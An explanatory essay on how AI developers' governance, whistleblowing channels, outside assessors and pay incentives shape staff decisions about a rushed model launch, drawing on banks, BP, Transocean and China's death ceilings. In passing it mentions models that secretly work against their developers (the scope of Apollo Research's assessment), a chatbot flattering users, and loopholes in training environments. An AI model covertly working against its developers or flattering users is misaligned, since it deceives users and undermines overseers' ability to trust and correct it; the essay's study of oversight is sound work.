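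The investors might have forced the same result without the staff's letter, since OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers. But a board that faces losing nearly its whole workforce has little left to govern, whether people are leaving out of greed or loyalty.

The dismissal is a poor guide to what would happen if a board only delayed a launch. An engineer with $6 million in shares might lose $120,000 if a three-week delay lowered their value by 2%, but she could lose nearly all of the $6 million if a fight over the chief executive destroyed the company. Staff therefore have much less reason to revolt over a delay, unless the chief executive refuses to accept it and the board has to choose between backing down and dismissing him.

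Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. The trust places another body between the directors and people who want higher profits. But no arrangement of voting shares can stop Anthropic's staff from resigning, and their large stakes would give them a strong financial reason to take sides.

### Risk officers and boards at banks

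Banks offer some evidence about which roles reduce risk, because they have long employed chief risk officers to restrain lenders and traders. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk management had less tail risk. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the financial crisis.

These results are compatible because "good governance" covers different jobs. A risk officer is supposed to refuse bad risks, whereas a shareholder-friendly board is supposed to do what shareholders want, and shareholders may want more risk when depositors or taxpayers will cover part of the losses. The same could happen at an AI developer whose failures mostly hurt outsiders. Making its board more independent of the chief executive would not make the company safer if the directors were just as keen to launch.

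The studies do not prove that appointing a powerful risk officer makes a company careful, because a bank that is already cautious might both appoint such an officer and avoid dangerous loans. Banks can also estimate risk from long records of bad loans, whereas a safety officer at an AI developer often has to judge a danger that has never caused a loss.

Few AI developers have written such a role into their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Only Anthropic's framework described a role similar to an executive risk officer. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, in which staff from outside the model team check whether that team followed the rules.

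The governance part of the study covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% on this part. A company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 75%, a larger gap than in any other part. The researchers suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis, because AI developers can borrow methods from other industries.

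The frameworks were often unclear about who made the final decision or could veto it, and used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as a pause. A tester who read such a framework in mid-May would not know whether the company had promised to wait. The scores measure whether a commitment exists in writing, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a company that writes little may do more than its score implies. Companies have also rewritten their frameworks since 2025.

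### Grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest grades in July 2026. The Institute chose the indicators and gathered the evidence, and seven outside experts graded each company against fixed standards, not against its rivals. The table shows the grades for governance and accountability, and the Institute's own scores for the quality of each company's policy on whistleblowing (employees reporting wrongdoing).

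| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade cover whistleblowing: how open the company's policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers the company's legal structure. None covers bonuses or promotions. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, which may be why Google DeepMind has a lower grade than OpenAI despite a slightly better policy score.

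The Institute could not check what companies told it, and it gave no points for a policy if it found no information about it. A low score can therefore reflect secrecy rather than bad practice. The Institute also acknowledges that its approach may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October or Anthropic's IPO filing.

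### Speaking up about a deadline

The detailed whistleblowing scores are more useful than the grades for judging what would happen to the tester. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all received full marks for protecting people who report poor risk management, which includes pressure to deploy a model despite worrying risks. On paper, these protections cover the tester's complaint.

The companies differ in how they handle staff complaints. Anthropic received full marks for letting people report anonymously and still exchange messages with the investigator, while OpenAI received none. OpenAI and Google received full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while Anthropic received none. A tester with a complaint about a product manager might prefer Anthropic's system, because he can answer technical questions while staying anonymous. He might prefer OpenAI's if the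 chief executive set the release date and will not move it, because he could use the separate channel.

With the launch two weeks away, a report also needs a quick response. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic received none for either. But feedback that took three months would arrive long after the 1 June launch. A reporting channel can help establish what went wrong, but customers will have the model before the investigation ends unless someone can pause the launch.

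None of the nine companies received any points for checking, for at least a year after an investigation, whether the person who spoke up had suffered for it. The tester most needs this protection because his next review is in July and his next chance of promotion may come later still.

Meta scored 4.7 for its policy, but the Institute criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta has told the Institute that it is writing new rules under which every report about AI risk will eventually reach its Chief AI Officer. That would ensure that someone senior hears bad news, but it could deter employees from complaining about that officer's own deadlines.

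Records of dismissals are harder to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company gave sexual discrimination as its reason. Outsiders cannot tell from the order of events whether her opposition played any part. Colleagues may still suspect that it did and stay silent out of fear, even if the company acted properly.

### Duties under state law

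State laws give employees some protection that a company cannot withdraw. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 forbid developers to retaliate against covered employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, both laws also require developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

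The tester might struggle to use the first of these grounds, because the authorities might not treat an attack on one hospital as a catastrophic risk, even though it would be terrible for the patients. He might do better to report a broken rule. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. He would have something definite to report if the framework promised a security test that the team skipped, but he might not if it promised only to take "appropriate" steps.

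A fine of that size is unlikely to change a launch decision by itself, because OpenAI, at its November rate of revenue, earns $1 million roughly every ten minutes. The publicity and the official investigation could cost a company far more. But a law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

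New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute uses the act as a reference for grading, but cites only the California and Illinois laws in its list of legal duties to protect whistleblowers.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

An outside assessor who hears bad news need not have a bonus that depends on the launch. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and in September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms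 have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz describes their terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; limits on publishing what employees say |
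| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says the assessors can see some of the same material as its researchers, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies. If an assessor's scope included the model in the disputed launch, the assessor might find the flaw even if the tester said nothing.

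Mowshowitz disputes that this amounts to the access employees have, because the assessments are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and they can talk only to some of its staff. He adds that none of the four will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, calls METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because the accord asked for less than Altman had promised.

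The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why the auditors had to. All three argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are in dispute with OpenAI over their dismissals, but they worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know what such work requires.

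OpenAI has a reasonable argument for some limits on the assessors. It had suffered several security failures by November, and each additional person who can read its source code and private messages could leak them. It says it designed the rules for the assessments, with the assessors' advice, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Those concerns justify vetting assessors and protecting secrets, but they are a weaker reason to exclude the company's compliance with its own rules from all four assessments.

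The publication terms affect what an employee gains by talking to an assessor. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Suppose the tester told Apollo that managers had ignored his warning. Apollo could publish the claim if it found his report in the test records. If it found nothing and OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal but not about the warning.

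OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment and decides whether to invite the assessors back, so those that want deeper access in future may also hesitate to embarrass the company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

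OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, so it would come closer than any current assessment to examining a dispute like the tester's.

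## Safety measures in pay and promotion

OpenAI, unlike its outside assessors, can change what the forty people in the disputed launch would earn by shipping on 1 June, because it writes the bonus terms and decides who gets promoted. It has several ways to make those rewards favour safety, but staff or managers can get around each of them.

| Design | Behaviour it encourages | How people could get round it |
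|---|---|---|
| Safety score as part of the bonus | Doing some safety work alongside capability work | Choose easy safety tasks or argue for a generous score |
| Minimum safety condition for any bonus | Meeting a basic standard before launch | Tune the model to the test or lobby for a low standard |
| Deferred pay | Avoiding faults that appear later | Move to a rival that replaces the lost pay |
| Clawback | Avoiding faults that appear after the company has paid | Spend the money or dispute who was to blame |
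| Credit for finding problems | Looking for faults and reporting them | Split one fault into several reports |
| Weaker capability bonuses | Caring less about the score and the date | Managers restore the pressure through promotions or access to chips |
| Cash instead of shares for risk evaluators | Judging risk without a stake in the share price | Set the cash by the company's valuation |

### What each design would do to the 1 June launch

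Suppose an engineer can earn a $200,000 bonus, with a quarter depending on a safety score and the rest on launching by 1 June. Fixing a flaw would raise the safety score from 60 to 100 out of 100, adding $20,000 to her bonus, but she would miss the launch date and lose $150,000. She would therefore earn $130,000 more by launching with the flaw, even though a 25% weight for safety looks substantial. The safety score would have to determine more than about 71% of the bonus for her to earn more by fixing the flaw.

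A stronger measure is to pay no launch bonus for a model that fails a minimum safety test, such as a test of network attacks. An employee then gains nothing by launching a model with that flaw. But she still gets $200,000 if the model passes by 1 June, so she has a reason to train it on that particular test. The company can reduce the temptation by moving the deadline whenever a fix needs more time.

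Deferred pay is pay that an employee earns now but receives later, so the company can cut it if problems appear. It does little to discourage staff from risking unlikely disasters. If a flaw has a 2% chance of causing harm, an employee whose $200,000 bonus is held for three years and cancelled if that harm occurs loses $4,000 on average. Clawback, the recovery of pay already handed over, is a weaker deterrent because the company has to get the money back. If it succeeded half the time, her expected loss would be $2,000. Both designs work better against faults that are common but slow to appear. If half of all rushed launches went wrong within three years, deferral would put $100,000 of her expected pay at risk.

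If the launch bonus is smaller, an engineer's concern for other people is more likely to stop her from launching. If the engineer in the earlier deadline example gives strangers' losses a tenth as much weight as her own, launching costs her the equivalent of about $101,000. She would launch for a bonus of $200,000 but not for one of $100,000.

Credit for finding problems would reward the tester instead of the engineer. The tester might receive $20,000 for a serious flaw once someone outside the team had confirmed it. That would offset part of what he risks in his July review, though it might help him more to have a promotion panel that the product manager does not control.

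### Why a clean record proves so little

A company that judges teams by whether they have caused a disaster will have trouble telling safer teams from riskier ones. A team with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 95.1% chance (0.99⁵) of going five years without one, and a team with a 0.1% chance each year has a 99.5% chance. If the company starts out thinking a team is equally likely to be either kind, five years without a disaster raise the probability that it is the safer kind from 50% to only 51.1%. The riskier team would have to work for about 69 years before it was more likely than not to have had a disaster.

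Paying for clean records therefore gives staff little reason to be careful. If the bonus is $200,000 after five clean years, a member of the safer team would receive only about $8,800 more on average. An engineer could lose far more than that by missing one launch date.

Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. Suppose each team has 100 near misses for every disaster. Over five years, the riskier team would average five near misses and the safer team 0.5. The riskier team would have less than a 1% chance of having no near misses, compared with about 61% for the safer team.

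Near misses are a good guide to the risk of disaster only if they have the same causes as disasters and people report them honestly. The injuries recorded at BP and Transocean did not have the same causes as disasters, and China's experience with limits on accidental deaths casts doubt on whether people report honestly.

### Injury rates at BP and Transocean

On 23 March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, managers had concentrated on preventing ordinary workplace injuries (personal safety) and had paid very little attention to keeping dangerous materials from leaking, burning or exploding (process safety).

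BP then funded an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reports that the panel found BP had greatly reduced personal injuries before the explosion and had wrongly taken this as a sign that its refineries were safe. Precautions that prevent personal injuries, such as holding a handrail, don't stop a tank from overflowing.

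The Chemical Safety Board, a US government agency, recommended that BP's senior executives use both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. Lagging indicators count past failures, such as leaks. Leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, measure whether protections are in place. The Chemical Safety Board also asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, who would presumably have been more likely to question a reassuring injury rate.

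Transocean tied pay to such rates when its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its proxy statement for that year, the company nonetheless claimed its "best year in safety performance". Transocean (2011) later explained the calculation in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

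Transocean based 25% of its executives' target bonus on safety, split equally between two measures. One was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. The result was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73, and the formula gave a payout of 95.2% of target.

The other measure scored each incident by how serious it could have been. An incident that might have needed minor first aid scored 1 point, and one that might have killed someone scored 30. The managers responsible for the rig assigned the score, subject to company review, so they had some opportunity to understate it. Transocean's total for 2010 was 35.4 points per 200,000 hours, better than the target of 38, which gave a payout of 134.8% under the formula.

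Even with honest scoring, a disaster could make up only a small part of this total. If a company's staff worked 40 million hours in a year and scored 35.4, they would accumulate 7,080 points. Nine deaths at 30 points each would account for only 270 points, less than 4% of the total. The scale also had no category for pollution, although oil flowed from the well for months.

The two formulas together would have paid 115% of the safety target. Because of the deaths, the board's pay committee cut the injury half to zero on the chief executive's recommendation. It left the severity half alone, so executives received 67.4% of the safety target. Transocean had missed its targets for finances and new rigs so badly that neither paid anything. Safety therefore accounted for about 17 of the 44.8 percentage points that executives received, more than a third of their bonus. Most of the rest came from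 installing new business software.

The committee had been harsher in earlier years. It cancelled the safety payout for 2008 largely because of deaths at work, and for 2009 it cancelled the executives' entire bonus after deaths in four of the company's operating regions. Executives could not have worked out from these decisions how much of their bonus they would lose after another death. A minimum safety condition in the written terms would have been more predictable, but it would have required the committee to withhold bonuses even after an accident that nobody could have prevented.

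*About Those Bonuses* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that Newman, the chief executive, and four colleagues later gave their safety bonuses, totaling more than $250,000, to a memorial fund. A fleet-wide average can improve while one rig becomes more dangerous. According to a further letter from Transocean, SEC staff also wanted investors to see how the Deepwater Horizon's severity score compared with those of about 130 other rigs.

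An AI developer could repeat both mistakes. If it judged safety by how often users complain about rude or false answers, complaints could fall while its models became better at breaking into computer networks. It could also miss one dangerous model by averaging across all its products.

### China's limits on accidental deaths

In 2004, China began tying officials' promotion prospects to safety. Each province received "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, and exceeding a ceiling would count against officials seeking promotion, a policy summed up as "no safety, no promotion". *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) examines the death counts that provinces reported.

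Researchers found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling for every category of accident. Suppose the ceiling is 500. Officials can reduce accidents, but luck should still leave some provinces at 495 and others at 505. If many report slightly fewer than 500 and hardly any report slightly more, somebody has probably changed the count, for example by recording a death in the wrong category or leaving it out.

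Real safety efforts by officials near the ceiling could explain some of the pattern. Officials who had reached 490 deaths by November might close dangerous mines until January. But they would struggle to control road accidents and fires precisely enough to produce a sharp break, so Fisman and Wang regard the break as a sign of manipulation.

The programme may also have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave safety incentives to city officials as well as provincial ones. City officials are closer to the mines and roads, so they can do more to prevent accidents, but they are also closer to the records and may find it easier to manipulate them. Provinces were not assigned these incentives at random, and those that adopted them may have been more serious about safety anyway.

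If an AI developer refused promotion to any manager with more than five serious incidents in a year, it should expect many managers who had more to report only five. It could reduce the temptation to underreport by taking the count from automatic monitoring logs and having someone outside the manager's team classify each incident. A gradual penalty would also help, because the sixth incident would then reduce a manager's chance of promotion no more than the fifth did.

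### Paying for work done

Measures of safety work avoid some of these problems because a company can check them before a launch and they depend less on luck. The company could count how many planned safety tests a team completed, or how many of its reported defects the team fixed. A careful team can do well on either measure every year, even when no disaster would have happened anyway.

Both counts reward quantity. A team can complete 100 quick tests and avoid the ten difficult ones most likely to find a defect. Fix rates, the share of reported defects that a team fixes, can favour teams that barely look for defects. If one team reports 12 defects and fixes 11, and another reports two and fixes both, the second has the better rate even though it may have missed ten defects.

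A company can measure how thoroughly reviewers look for faults by planting some. If it adds 20 training environments with known loopholes to the review queue and reviewers catch 16, they are probably missing about a fifth of similar real loopholes. The company could reward reviewers for the share of planted loopholes they catch, which they cannot raise by splitting a fault into several reports or by staying silent. The method fails if reviewers learn which environments are planted, or if real loopholes are harder to spot. The company would also have to remove the planted environments before training.

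Microsoft offers the closest example from a large AI company. In 2024, after a US government review board criticised its security culture, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and added security to every employee's performance review. These rules concern the security of its products and systems, which overlaps with AI safety but does not include problems such as a chatbot flattering its users.

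Reviews of this kind depend mostly on work done, since employees describe what they have contributed to security. This lets a thoughtful engineer get credit for a repair that no customer notices, but it can also reward a less thoughtful one for a convincing description of routine work. Microsoft has since published reports on its security programme, but these cannot be used to separate the effect of pay from that of new engineering rules and extra staff. The July 2025 attack, in which hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software at organisations around the world, does not show the effect of pay either, because nobody knows how many such attacks there would have been under the old pay rules.

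In 2024, after a panel blew out of one of its airliners in flight, Boeing made safety and quality the largest part of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division. Financial results had previously counted most. The change applied to ordinary staff as well as executives, which is important if the workers who assemble the aircraft feel pressure from the production schedule. Boeing has since replaced its chief executive and worked under closer supervision from the US aviation regulator, so any improvement in its aircraft could have come from those changes instead.

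No AI developer is known to have published a formula that ties staff or executive pay to the safety of its models, though some may tie pay to safety under private terms.

### Whether safety pay could backfire

Paying for safety work might make people less motivated if they would have done it anyway. A tester who looks for flaws because he cares about hospitals may start to see them as a source of bonus points, and stop looking once he has earned enough. In the earlier multitask example, an engineer with no bonuses gains 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit of safety work and does 0.67 units. Suppose the company offers a safety bonus of 0.2 per unit, and being paid cuts her satisfaction to 0.6. Her total reward per unit falls to 0.8, and she does only 0.4 units. A bonus of 1 would raise her total reward to 1.6 and her safety work to about 1.47 units.

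In this example, a token bonus for safety work is worse than none, while a large one outweighs the lost satisfaction. Companies that can measure safety work only roughly might therefore do better to reduce capability bonuses and pay no bonus for safety work. Even then, staff would not have purely professional motives, because they own shares and want promotions, and both share values and promotions may depend on launches.

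The other danger is that staff will not report incidents. Suppose forty people will each receive $20,000 if their team has fewer than five security incidents this year, and they have had four. Reporting a fifth would cost the team $800,000. Whoever notices it could feel pressure to stay quiet even without threats from colleagues, because everyone knows about the loss. China's death counts make this a serious objection to any bonus for low counts.

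A company can remove much of the incentive to hide incidents by paying for reports and penalising concealment. A team would lose nothing for an incident it reported itself, but would lose its bonus if auditors or monitoring software found the incident first. Staff would then have a reason to report early, but also a reason to argue that whatever auditors found was trivial, so somebody independent would still have to judge each case.

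### What banks learned about deferral and clawback

Banks have more experience than other companies with pay that can be taken back. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators blamed bonuses that rewarded a year's profits before anyone knew whether the loans were good. European Union law now requires banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who can expose the bank to large risks, and 60% when the bonus is particularly large, generally for four to five years. If problems appear in that time, the bank can reduce the amount it still owes (known as malus). It must also be able to claw back bonuses it has already paid.

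American rules for listed companies are much narrower. They require companies to recover executives' excess incentive pay from the previous three years when the companies have to correct their accounts, for example because they misreported revenue, whether or not the executives were at fault. An AI developer that launched a dangerous model would not have to recover pay under these rules unless it also had to correct its accounts.

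Evidence is mixed on whether deferring bonuses makes people more careful. In an experiment with bank loan officers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper found that bonuses did less to improve how carefully officers screened borrowers when payment was deferred. People value money less when it arrives later, so deferral can reduce effort as well as haste.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) examined the related idea that executives who own many shares will protect their companies. They found no evidence that banks did better in the financial crisis when their chief executives' incentives were closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares in advance and lost very large sums.

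The bankers' losses suggest that many of them did not see the danger. Deferring pay, for however long, will likewise not stop an engineer who is sure that her model is safe, but it can deter someone who knows about a flaw and hopes to leave before it causes harm. Deferred pay also has an advantage over share ownership, because a company can cancel it after a reckless launch even if the share price has risen.

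AI developers already defer very large amounts of staff pay. According to figures in IBTimes UK, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98.2 billion more than their exercise price on 30 June 2026, and roughly $48.1 billion of that was in options that had not vested or could not yet be exercised. The company could build on this existing deferral by adding a term that cancels part of an unvested award if an independent inquiry finds that the holder concealed a safety problem.

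Other terms can undo deferral by letting awards vest early. Financial Express reports that the unvested options of Anthropic's finance chief would vest early if the company changed hands under certain conditions, a right worth about $134 million at the end of 2025. When Transocean's previous chief executive, Robert Long, retired on 28 February 2010, seven weeks before the explosion, the pay committee let all his options and time-based shares vest at once. Some of his other awards still depended on the share price over the following years.

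A clawback could recover at most a small part of the damage from a true disaster. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A clawback is meant to change what people do beforehand, so it has to cover conduct they can control, such as hiding a test result.

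### Cash for the people who judge risk

Risk evaluators are staff who test whether a model is dangerous and advise on whether to launch it. AI developers can pay them partly in shares, whose value may fall if they recommend a delay. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, whose job is to reduce harms such as cyberattacks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Suppose the person hired holds $3 million in shares and expects their value to fall by 5% if a launch is stopped. Advice that stopped a launch would then cost her $150,000, more than a quarter of her salary.

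Paying evaluators entirely in cash would remove most of this conflict. This need not cost much, since evaluators are a small part of the workforce. Anthropic already applies the principle to its five trustees, who are not allowed to own its shares.

Some people argue that evaluators should own shares because a warning that costs the evaluator $150,000 is hard to dismiss as excessive caution. Colleagues may also trust an evaluator who has the same financial interests as they do more than one who seems to belong to a separate group. These arguments have some force at a company where the evaluator has to persuade a sceptical chief executive. They have much less at a company with a firm rule against launching a model that fails a test, because the result then matters more than who reports it.

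The financial conflict could also affect the evaluator's judgement before she says anything. She might run one more test in the hope of a better result, or describe a 2% risk as "low". She would then never send the costly signal. This risk seems a good reason to prefer cash.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares leaves other pressures in place. An evaluator may still own shares from an earlier job at the company, hope to move to a product team or depend on a product manager for her rating. To reduce these pressures, the company would have to buy out her old shares and give someone else control of her reviews. It would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, because chief executives often make the final decision on a launch and usually own far more shares than anyone on the testing team.

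### The EU Code of Practice

The most direct official guidance on how AI developers should reward staff who manage risk is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025 and helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's obligations apply either way. Signatories can show that they meet those obligations by following the Code, while other companies must find another way to show it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

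Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the 28 signatories listed in April 2026. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not listed.

In Commitment 8 of the Code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most advanced models), to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote "a healthy risk culture". The Code presumes that a company has kept the first promise if it meets four conditions. A board committee or similar body must oversee risk management, and the executives who run research or products must manage the risks that their work creates. An executive who runs neither must support and monitor this risk management, and an internal auditor or similar party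 must assure the board that it is adequate.

Incentives appear only in a list of examples of a healthy risk culture. One example is a company that gives the staff who assess and reduce systemic risk enough independence, and sets incentives that discourage taking too much of that risk and favour an "unbiased assessment" of the dangers its models pose.

This wording leaves companies much freedom. The Code joins its examples with "and/or", so a signatory could cite staff surveys or an active reporting channel and leave its bonuses unchanged. The pay example also concerns staff who assess or reduce risk, so in the disputed launch it would cover the tester, but probably not the product manager or the engineers whose bonuses depend on the 1 June date. The Code does not mention deferral, clawback or payment in cash.

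Another example in the list, which is close to the tester's problem, counts a negative performance evaluation as retaliation, alongside dismissal and demotion. But it protects people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and the tester has so far told only his managers.

Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks only where necessary to assess or reduce risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office has better access because companies must keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management and provide this information on request. The Code does not list pay records as part of this information, but the AI Office could reasonably argue that evaluators' pay terms should be included if a company relies on them as evidence of its risk culture.

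The AI Office could then ask for evaluators' bonus terms, the forms used to rate them and the names of the managers who decide their ratings. It could also compare the ratings of people who opposed a launch with those of people who approved one, but this would rarely prove much, because a company with a dozen evaluators might block only one or two launches a year. The written terms would be easier to judge, since an evaluator has a clear conflict of interest if a product manager sets their bonus and the bonus depends on the launch date.
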